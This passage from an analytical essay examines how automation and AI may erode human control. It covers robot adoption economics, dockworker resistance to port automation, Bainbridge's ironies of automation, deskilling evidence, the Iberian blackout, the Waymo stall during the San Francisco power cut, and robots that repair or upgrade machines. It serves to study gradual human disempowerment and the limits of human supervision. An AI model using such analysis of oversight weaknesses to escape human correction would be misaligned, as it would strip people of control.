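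Binder expects adoption to be fast because the returns would be high. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, would save $720 a day and pay for itself in six weeks. This estimate leaves out electricity, repairs and installation, and assumes the robot can do the whole job. If it replaced only one worker on a 40-hour week, it would pay for itself in 25 weeks, which is still very short for industrial equipment. The obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe would have to be large to keep companies from making such an investment for decades. Their argument is more convincing for today's robots, which usually can't do the whole job.

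### Organised resistance

Slow adoption would also give people more time to object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises gradual scenarios for leaving such objections out. He reads Kulveit and colleagues as including only feedback that makes the problem worse, such as when companies grow rich from AI and use the money to weaken the rules on it. He says they ignore feedback that would counter the problem, such as when job losses lead to strikes and the strikes lead to limits on automation. As a result, the society in their scenario slides towards catastrophe with little opposition.

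People have often opposed new technology. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who demanded protection from AI in 2023. He expects opinion to divide between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or autonomy to it. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths because their institutions differ. Fear of advanced AI might redirect its development before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

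Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether governments could restrain the economy, and argue that the attempt could backfire. For example, if a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, those people depend more on the government, while it depends less on their taxes. But Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues give little attention to people who organise and refuse to cooperate. He doesn't claim that such people will win, and notes that machine-breaking often had only short-lived effects and that governments may suppress resistance and become more entrenched as a result. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

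Resistance by American dockworkers recently did change the outcome. In October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped container traffic on the East and Gulf coasts for three days. It was their first coastwide strike since 1977, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. They returned to work after employers agreed to raise wages by 62 per cent over six years. Fortune (2025) reports that this truce depended on a deal about automation by 15 January, which the two sides reached a week early. *Done Deal* (Schuler, 2025) reports that nearly 99 per cent of the union's members approved the contract, which runs until September 2030. It covers about 35 ports, according to The Maritime Executive.

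USMX's published text of the contract sets these main terms on automation:

- Employers may not build fully automated terminals or use fully automated container equipment, which the contract defines as "devoid of human interaction".
- They may not use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships.
- Operators may work new yard cranes, which stack containers on land, from a distance. But they must have control of the load when the crane serves a ship or a truck, and each crane needs at least one operator whenever ship and gate work happen at the same time.
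- An employer that wants to introduce other new technology must negotiate staffing with the local union for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, a joint committee considers the dispute, and then an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
- A terminal that breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may stop work.

The union can delay a machine and bargain over who works with it, but can't always block the machine, because the arbitrator may side with the employer.

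Some of this was already in place. The ban on full automation dates to 2018, according to a union statement in Railway Age's *Rail-Mounted Gantry Cranes at Center of Port Labor Talks Impasse*. The previous contract also required agreement on staffing before employers introduced semi-automated equipment, as Fortune (2024) reports. USMX said before the deal that it only wanted to use equipment that existing contracts allowed, so keeping the ban may have been a small concession.

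The clearer gain was in jobs. Labor Notes reports that employers agreed to add one job for each semi-automated crane, including cranes already in use. But at a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, workers lift and place containers by video, which lets the employer assign several cranes to one person. The added workers in New Jersey will maintain the cranes rather than operate them, and the terminal will still need fewer people than a traditional one. Automation will also keep spreading. At the time of the deal, the Port of Virginia had 116 semi-automated cranes and planned to add 36 more.

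The contract's definition of full automation also leaves terminals free to automate a lot of their work. During the talks, the union claimed that yard cranes already did 95 per cent of their work automatically. The union had reason to choose a high figure, but if it is roughly right, a terminal can obey the ban while people do about 5 per cent of the yard crane work.

Even that small share helps people keep practical control. Workers who operate and repair the cranes can see what the cranes are doing and stop them. The terminal can't run for long without these workers, which also makes their strikes effective, and Labor Notes says employers want automated equipment partly to weaken strikes. On the West Coast, where dockworkers have a different union and contract, autonomous trucks and cranes have entirely replaced human operators at the Long Beach Container Terminal. Employers on both coasts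 could buy similar machines, so the difference suggests that bargaining mattered, although local costs and traffic may also have contributed.

### When restraints hold

Binder doubts that restraints like this can stop automation in the long run, because production would move elsewhere. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring state would build the factories and take the profits. If the United States gave up the robots and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would fail unless they could stop every other country from acquiring the robots. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, and thinks some country would always choose to grow that fast.

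His argument is much stronger for goods that can be shipped than for services that people need locally. Factories that make resin or steel compete with factories abroad, so a country that requires human approval may import more from one that doesn't. A water utility has no such competitor, so Melbourne can keep operators at its pumping stations for as long as its customers are willing to pay for them. Robotaxis have to operate where their passengers are, so a city or state has real power over them. Ports are an intermediate case, because shippers can send some cargo through another port, but a single contract covers the East and Gulf coasts, so a terminal there can't easily win business from its neighbours by dropping the contract's rules.

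Kulveit and colleagues raise a different problem, which also applies to local services: economic power can be used to change the rules. They cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence governments and public attitudes, and they say AI companies already have reason to oppose some regulation to protect future profits. The more expensive a limit on AI is, the more companies gain by evading it or getting it repealed. If only some countries adopt such limits, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard most limits on AI as stopgaps.

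Despite their economic power and recent large profits, the port employers made concessions to the union, partly because it had political support. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly opposed port automation in December 2024. The employers also made concessions because ships could not unload without the union's members. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose this kind of leverage as AI provides an alternative to human workers.

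Restraint is therefore most likely to last where customers can't easily switch to a more automated rival, where one rule binds all the competitors, and where human approval prevents losses large enough to justify its cost. It also depends on people acting while others still need their work. Unions and regulators will have many chances to set terms if adoption takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but perhaps only one if it takes a few years. The dockworkers' contract expires on 30 September 2030. If the terminals can run for weeks without dockworkers by then, employers will have much less reason to fear another strike.

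## Why human supervisors lose the ability to step in

Keeping a person in charge of an automated machine is only useful if that person can take over when the machine fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the first well-known account of why this is so difficult. It pointed out that designers who regard human operators as unreliable still leave them the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over in an emergency. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the job, which used to give operators the practice they needed for the hard parts.

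Any one of four problems can be enough to make a supervisor fail. Their skills fade without practice, their attention drops when the system rarely fails, events move faster than they can react, or the system becomes too complex for them to work out what has gone wrong.

### The time condition

To prevent harm, people have to notice a fault, find its cause, choose a response and carry it out before the fault does damage. If every time is measured in minutes, the condition is:

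detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time from the start of the fault until harm

For example, suppose the cooling pump fails on a chemical vessel, which will then reach its temperature limit in 10 minutes. The operators notice the rising temperature after 5 minutes and take another 4 to trace it to the pump. They take 1 more minute to decide to start the spare pump, which takes 2 minutes to stop the rise. Their response takes 12 minutes in total, so the vessel passes its limit 2 minutes before the cooling takes effect.

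| Minutes (invented figures) | Late detection | Earlier alarm | Earlier alarm, operators out of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Decision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total response | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Time until the limit | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A more sensitive alarm that sounds after 1 minute would let the operators finish with 2 minutes to spare. But if they are out of practice, they may lose all that gain looking for the cause and fumbling with the spare pump.

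The automatic controller can also delay detection. Bainbridge warned that it can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it. If the pump wears out slowly, the controller opens the cooling valve a little further each hour, and the temperature stays on target. The operators see nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to climb. An alarm for unusual valve movements could warn them hours earlier.

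### Skills fade without practice

Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while beginners tend to make it overshoot and swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who only monitor a machine may become beginners again, yet they have to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running the process themselves, which later generations would not have done.

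In 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. This suggests that mental skills may fade faster than manual ones, which would be a problem for supervisors whose main task in an emergency is diagnosis.

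More recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off at random depending on the date. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

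The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

However, this was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Patients were not randomly assigned to be examined before or after the software arrived, although the days with AI were chosen at random. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have been different. The centres with the highest detection rates saw the largest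 falls, which could also happen if their rates that autumn had been unusually high by chance.

Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Their own performance may have fallen by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between the earlier and later patients.

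Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to overreliance. If they are right, the doctors' attention may have suffered more than their skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal". The Polish result therefore justifies a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence that AI makes experts lose their skills within months.

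### Attention drops when little goes wrong

Supervisors who have kept all their skills can still fail to notice when they need to step in. Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth, published in 1950, as showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. She concluded that people cannot monitor for rare faults, and that plants need automatic alarms to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings at set times to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

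The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tested a similar problem in 1993 with a simplified flight simulator. Volunteers steered and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. If the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught only about a third of the faults it missed. If its reliability kept changing, they caught about four-fifths. Volunteers who had no task except watching the gauges did much better.

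The volunteers were not professional pilots, and the system failed far more often than a real one would. Real supervisors therefore have less reason to expect a fault, although they have more training and more to lose. Their inattention can be sensible, because an operator with three other jobs would waste most of her day if she kept checking a controller that makes one mistake a year. Bainbridge rejected the idea of making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

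She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on training, because operators get so little practice on the job. Owners under pressure to cut costs are likely to spend less on training instead.

### Events outrun human reaction

Some faults develop too quickly for even a perfectly trained and attentive person to respond in time. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in more than 20 years. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

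The voltage in Spain rose too high. Generators disconnect automatically when this happens, to prevent damage. But some of the Spanish generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a form of power that moves back and forth on a grid without doing useful work. Each disconnection therefore pushed the voltage up further, which caused more generators to disconnect. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives this sequence:

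- 12:32:57: Generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada.
- 12:33:16: Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz.
- 12:33:17: Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces.
- 12:33:19: The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe.
- 12:33:21: All the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect.

The whole sequence took 24 seconds. Spain had shunt reactors, which can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. According to Power Magazine, swings on the grid had made the voltage too low only minutes earlier, and operators had responded by disconnecting some of the reactors, which left less protection when the voltage rose.

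A faster alarm at 12:32:57 would not have helped much, because the operators would still have had only 24 seconds to diagnose the problem, choose a response and carry it out. They might have done more with an earlier warning. The voltage had varied noticeably since 10:30, but an operator cannot tell from a varying voltage that a collapse is two hours away.

In ENTSO-E's account, ordinary protective equipment disconnected the generators and AI played no part. The problem of failures too fast for people to handle is therefore much older than learned controllers. Bainbridge had already advised that people should handle a shutdown only if they can safely leave the process for several minutes while they work out what is happening. She wrote that failures within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought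 they should not build the plant.

### Systems too complex to diagnose

Extra time does little to help people who can't work out what is wrong. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. More than 100 alarms sounded within minutes. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back its emergency supply. They took more than two hours to stop the leak, and part of the reactor core melted.

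The operators at Three Mile Island had plenty of information, but much of it was irrelevant and one crucial light was misleading. Spain's grid operators could not see in real time how far the reactive power from generators fell short of what the grid needed, according to pv magazine.

AI makes diagnosis harder because the fault may lie in the controller's decisions as well as in the equipment. Companies install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so, as Bainbridge noted, the operator can't check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, and may have no good basis for doing so. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A learned controller is even harder to check, because nobody wrote the rules it follows.

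An AI controller might lower the temperature in a vessel just as the pressure starts to rise, either because it has detected a dangerous reaction early or because it is responding to a broken sensor. The operator could cause an accident by overriding it in the first case, or allow one by leaving it alone in the second. She can't easily tell the two apart unless she can see which readings led to the decision.

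Bainbridge proposed making the computer work by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. A company under competitive pressure like that on the invented Birch plant may be unable to accept the lost efficiency.

### When every machine needs help at once

One person can supervise many machines if the machines fail rarely and at different times. Robotaxi companies depend on this. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies how often their remote assistants intervene, and none disclosed it.

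On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote assistant to confirm it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

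Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed, which left some cars standing at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, some of them caused by ordinary traffic. In more than 96 per cent of cases, the car drove on by itself.

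The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had far fewer cars in the area. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including one at a substation.

The jam formed quickly because a queue grows whenever requests arrive faster than people can answer them. If ten assistants each handle one request a minute, nobody waits long on a normal day, when four requests arrive each minute. If a power cut raises that to 15, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes, even though every assistant is working at full speed. The company could have hired enough people to handle 15 requests a minute, but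 on a normal day most of them would have nothing to do.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars, Fortune (2025) reports. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have problems. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the cars could have been harder to reach just when they needed help. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who helps one car at a time may therefore have to free them in a particular order.

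City officials had no quick way to stop the cars themselves. SFCTA says Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, says that dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and that it halted service after the mayor contacted its co-chief executive.

Afterwards, Waymo added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, which should speed up detection. It also created a way to tell the cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask for human confirmation less often. Human confirmation had been too slow for a large fleet, so the second change is a reasonable fix for the traffic jam, but it raises the delegation level because the cars decide more on their own.

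A shared fault can stop a fleet without any power cut. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at the same time in Wuhan, and some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026).

### Average safety and the ability to recover

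One objection is that automation prevents more accidents than it causes. Waymo's cars, for instance, appear to injure far fewer people than human drivers do over the same distance. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* also lists a lack of automation among the blackout's causes, and automatic switching of the shunt reactors might have lowered the voltage in time.

Automation may well improve average safety, but it can also make failures harder to recover from. In an invented example, 100 plants run by hand each have one accident a year costing $1 million, for a total of $100 million a year. Automation prevents 80 per cent of these accidents, which cuts the annual loss to $20 million. But the plants now use the same software, and about once in 20 years a fault disables all of them. Because nobody remembers how to run them by hand, the damage comes to $600 million.

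Spread over 20 years, the large failure adds $30 million a year to the automated plants' losses. They lose an average of $50 million a year, half as much as the old plants. But in a year when the large failure happens, they lose about $620 million, while the old plants usually lost about $100 million. If the chance of the large failure is 5 per cent each year, there is a 77 per cent chance that it won't happen in the first five years, and the plants' early record would then make automation look even safer than it is.

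Whether the owners should automate depends on whether they could survive the bad year. A company that can absorb a loss of $620 million should probably automate. A city that could lose its water for a month may be unable to take the same risk, even if automation makes its supply more reliable on average.

On a smaller scale, Waymo's cars show a similar pattern, handling normal conditions very well but having trouble with the unexpected, as Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. One tried to pass a police car that was weaving across a motorway to hold back traffic. California regulators later banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several incidents. A low crash rate over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how the cars will behave in an unusual situation, or of how quickly someone can correct them.

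Machines react much faster than people, so people may not need to step in for faults that engineers have foreseen. But automatic defences can fail, as they did during the Iberian blackout. The defence plans disconnected some customers to save the rest of the grid, but this could not stop the collapse because the problem was excessive voltage. Some regions then waited up to 16 hours for power, which heise online says was a very good recovery time for a failure of that size. In a recovery that long, how fast operators react matters much less than whether they know how to restart a grid, and they get little practice at this on a grid that almost never fails.

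## Machines that repair and upgrade themselves

A plant whose operators have forgotten how to run it by hand still needs mechanics to replace worn bearings and frayed cables. Until machines can do these repairs, the plant depends on people, even if nobody supervises it well. Upgrades affect control differently from repairs because they leave people with a version of the machine they have yet to learn, rather than restoring one they know.

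### One repair in seven steps

Suppose a bearing begins to wear in a pump at a water plant. Getting the pump back to work takes seven steps.

1. Notice the fault. Sensors measure the pump's vibration and temperature, and software raises an alarm when they drift from the usual pattern, often weeks before the bearing fails. If a machine has only a dial, a camera can read it. Google DeepMind (2026) tested its Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 model on reading instruments, and it did better than two of Google's earlier models.
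2. Diagnose it. A worn bearing, a bent shaft and a loose bolt shake the pump in different ways, so software can often suggest the cause. Language models can also search manuals and repair records. When the readings fit several causes, a mechanic takes off a cover and looks.
3. Order the part. Software can check the stores and place an order, much as the shop agent Luna buys stock. A person usually unloads the delivery.
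4. Isolate the machine. A mechanic cuts the power at a switch, closes the valves on either side, drains the pump and checks that nothing can move. American workplace rules don't accept a stop button or a software command for this. Each mechanic hangs a personal padlock on the switch, which nobody else may normally remove.
5. Replace the part. The mechanic unbolts the coupling, pulls off the old bearing, cleans the shaft, presses on the new bearing and lines up the pump and motor to within a fraction of a millimetre.
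6. Test the repair. Software can run the pump and compare its vibration with the old pattern. The mechanic looks for leaks and listens for odd noises.
7. Restart. Once the mechanic has removed the padlock, software can start the pump as it does on any other day.

Software can already do most of the work of noticing faults, ordering parts and restarting machines, and a good part of the diagnosis and testing. Isolating the pump and replacing the bearing are still almost entirely manual. The exceptions are mostly jobs that engineers designed for a machine. In July 2025, for example, the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot that changes its own battery in about three minutes. The battery and charging station were made for the purpose, so the battery is much easier to reach than a bearing in a 30-year-old pump.

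Owners fit machines with power switches that can be padlocked off, to protect people who reach inside. The padlock also gives people some control of the plant, because no program can start a pump while its power switch is locked off. If only robots reached inside the machines, owners would have less reason to pay for these switches.

Machines have long been strong and precise enough for much of this work. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that surgeons and underwater builders also use remote-controlled machines. He concludes that robots mainly need a competent controller. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, also thinks robots are limited more by the AI that controls them than by their hardware. But the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the hardware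 falls well short too, because robot hands are clumsy and robots break down too often.

### What general-purpose robots can do

A general-purpose robot can do many kinds of manual work without being rebuilt or reprogrammed for each. Most attempts to build one now use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. Developers usually train the model on recordings of people steering robots by remote control, then on examples of the particular job.

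Google DeepMind gave its robotics partners a new model of this kind in November 2026, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable. It controlled Apollo 2 humanoids, made by the American firm Apptronik, on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked metal brackets out of bins and set them in trays in the order the line needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that they succeeded 96 per cent of the time and that the company calls this a pilot.

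凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that Google did not disclose how long the pilot lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran. Without those figures, it's hard to tell how much help the robots would need. If a robot handled one bracket every 50 seconds, a 4 per cent failure rate would mean about three mistakes an hour. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said that eliminating the last 4 per cent would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*.

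Some tests of the previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, were closer to repair work. An Apollo robot with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts but screwed one in only 36 per cent of the time, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*. If the two success rates are independent, the robot would complete a full bulb change about one time in three. Google says version 2.5 raised success rates by between 30 and 100 per cent, depending on the task. A gain in that range would raise the success rate for screwing in a bulb to between 47 and 72 per cent, which is still too low for repair work.

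*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt, Meister and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually frank account from Siemens of a trial at a plant in Erlangen, Germany. The trial tested π0.5, a model from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence. Two robot arms had to take a clear plastic bag, which held a manual and a cable, from a pile and tuck it into a box so that the lid would close flat.

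The team recorded 2,535 demonstrations, or about ten hours of work. They also fixed the box and bin in place and added lights. Even so, they had to give up on shaking the bag to settle its contents and curling it to fit, which people do without thinking. Repeated motions like shaking were hard for the model to learn because it had no memory.

The final success rate "did not meet expectations". In 65 per cent of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product, and in 23 per cent the robot picked up more than one bag. Many failures happened because the cameras had a poor view. Physical Intelligence itself reported better results in November 2025, when it said that a later model, which had also practised on real robots, had made espresso for 13 hours.

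Several manufacturers have also tried humanoids on production jobs, for between an hour and most of a year. BMW used one from the California company Figure at its South Carolina plant, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen Kuavo robots at the Chinese bearing maker ZhaoFeng. The phone and electric car maker Xiaomi tested a humanoid in its own car factory in March 2026, according to Astera's *Робот Xiaomi отработал полную восьмичасовую смену на автозаводе*. Innovation Post's *Novares testa l'umanoide Unitree in fabbrica* describes the shortest of these trials, at a Spanish plant of the parts supplier Novares.

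| Job | Time worked | Result | Time per part or cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading sheet metal at BMW | Over 1,250 hours in 11 months | 90,000 parts | About 50 seconds |
| Loading bearing parts at ZhaoFeng | About 1,000 hours in a year | Over 60,000 parts, success above 98 per cent | 35 to 40 seconds, against about 15 for a skilled worker |
| Fitting nuts at Xiaomi | 3 hours | 90.2 per cent success at fitting both sides together | 76 seconds |
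| One task at Novares, learned from 12 demonstrations | 1 hour | 200 cycles | 18 seconds |

ZhaoFeng's 1,000 hours are probably the total for all its robots, because loading 60,000 parts at that speed takes only about 600 hours. If so, each robot worked about 80 hours in the year, or two working weeks. The jobs were also narrow. Figure's robot did one operation for 11 months in an area that people had prepared for it, and the Kuavo robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. According to Centrum.cz, carmakers publish almost no comparisons of robot and human speed, so ZhaoFeng's figure is useful, though unfavorable to the robots.

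A staged demonstration shows that a robot can do something at least once, while a measured trial counts the attempts, the failures and the times people had to help. Many announcements fall somewhere between the two. In November 2026 Xiaomi said its humanoids had sorted car panels for 8 hours and 5 minutes, and released a six-minute video, sped up by as much as 100 times. The robots stopped twice to recharge, and one dropped a panel that another robot had to retrieve. Xiaomi did not say how long the stops lasted or whether people stepped in, according to Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce*.

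Figure's tests in homes are more informative, although the company ran them itself. Its robots completed 56 per cent of trials of chores such as folding towels in 30 unfamiliar homes, and partly finished tasks did not count (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). Purchase plans are weaker evidence of what robots can do. The logistics company GXO may take up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

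### How often robots break down

Companies seldom publish how long their robots run between failures. City News Service reports that the Kuavo robots' average time between failures meets the required standard, which is too vague to show how long they run. Figure said after the BMW trial that the forearm failed most often. In October 2026 it announced that a newer robot had walked on a treadmill for nine days in a test meant to continue until something broke, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). The robot was connected to a power cable, and walking does little to test how long hands and forearms last.

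Lee gives the example of a robot that isn't worth buying because it goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. If 1,000 robots each broke down once every 168 working hours, or a week of running day and night, and each repair took a mechanic two hours, the fleet would have about six breakdowns an hour and keep about 12 mechanics busy at all times. If the robots ran for 2,000 hours between failures, one mechanic would be enough. Better motors could therefore eliminate most of the repair jobs before robots can repair each other.

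### Can robots do without touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have made robot vacuum cleaners and factory robots, thinks current humanoids will never be good with their hands. He points out in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that computers learned to transcribe speech, label pictures and write text from huge amounts of data, which engineers first put into a suitable form. The engineers could do this because people had spent decades or longer developing ways to record and transmit sound, images and language. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. Developers therefore train humanoids mostly on video, which Brooks thinks leaves out much of the information needed to control a hand.

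Brooks expects more than ten years to pass before anyone makes a profit from humanoids with even minimal dexterity. Jensen Huang has called useful humanoids a "few-years-away problem", Scientific American reports. Both men have a commercial interest, since Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips for robots and Brooks now sells warehouse robots on wheels. Brooks bases his view partly on the importance of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He describes two videos from a laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Brooks also argues that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, while most robots learn only which movement to make in response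 to what they sense at that moment.

The light-bulb results fit Brooks's argument, because fitting a bulb means sensing when the thread catches. But the woman with numb fingertips did light the match. A worker who took four times as long would be useless on an assembly line, but a robot that took eight hours overnight to replace a bearing, instead of two, might be good enough. She had an advantage over robots, though, because she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand.

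One reply to Brooks is that robots could use other sensors. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion between Cotra and Lee, mentions the comparison with self-driving cars. Their cameras can't do everything an eye can, but the cars also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Industrial screwdrivers are an example closer to repair work, since many can detect a crossed thread from the resistance on the motor, without anything like a fingertip.

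Binder thinks simple grippers will often be enough. He notes that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. This is good evidence that a crude hand can do such work, but weaker evidence that a robot could do it with one, because the wearer has a human brain and can feel the cable pull against the body.

Engineers could also make the work easier for robots. Binder suggests mounting tools directly on a robot's arm, so that it doesn't need fingers to hold them. Lee, who is otherwise sceptical, accepts that cheap and reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with "bigger knobs or something". A pump maker might put the bearing, seal and shaft in one cartridge that a robot could slide out. This argument is convincing for new plants. In old ones, rebuilding often costs more than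 the robot, which according to Centrum.cz is the main reason carmakers want humanoids.

Redesign would also affect whether mechanics can take over when the robots fail. They couldn't do so in a plant with cartridges too heavy to lift and no room for a person to stand.

### Code, settings and chips

AI already helps to upgrade machines, and much of this work requires no physical work on the machine. Since 2024 Siemens has sold an assistant that writes code for programmable logic controllers like the one at Winneke. An engineer describes what the machine should do, then checks the code and loads it onto the controller.

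Mohamad Fakih and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, built a stricter version in 2024. A language model wrote the code, and other programs checked that it would run and that it obeyed rules such as never heating an empty tank. These checks covered only the rules that someone had thought to write. Any errors went back to the model for another attempt, which raised the success rate from 47 to 72 per cent, with models that are now far out of date.

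Tuning changes a controller's settings, such as how strongly it reacts when a level is too low. Controllers have been able to tune themselves since the 1980s. On command, they disturb the process slightly, measure how it responds and calculate new settings, which an engineer can accept or reject. Retraining a learned controller on new data may change its whole behaviour instead of a few numbers that an engineer can read.

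AI has also helped design the chips that run AI. Google used its AlphaChip system to arrange the components on several generations of its own AI chips, although outside researchers have disputed how much better it is than ordinary design software. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is more general. People give it some code and a program that scores the results. Language models propose changes, the scoring program tests them, and the next round starts from the best versions.

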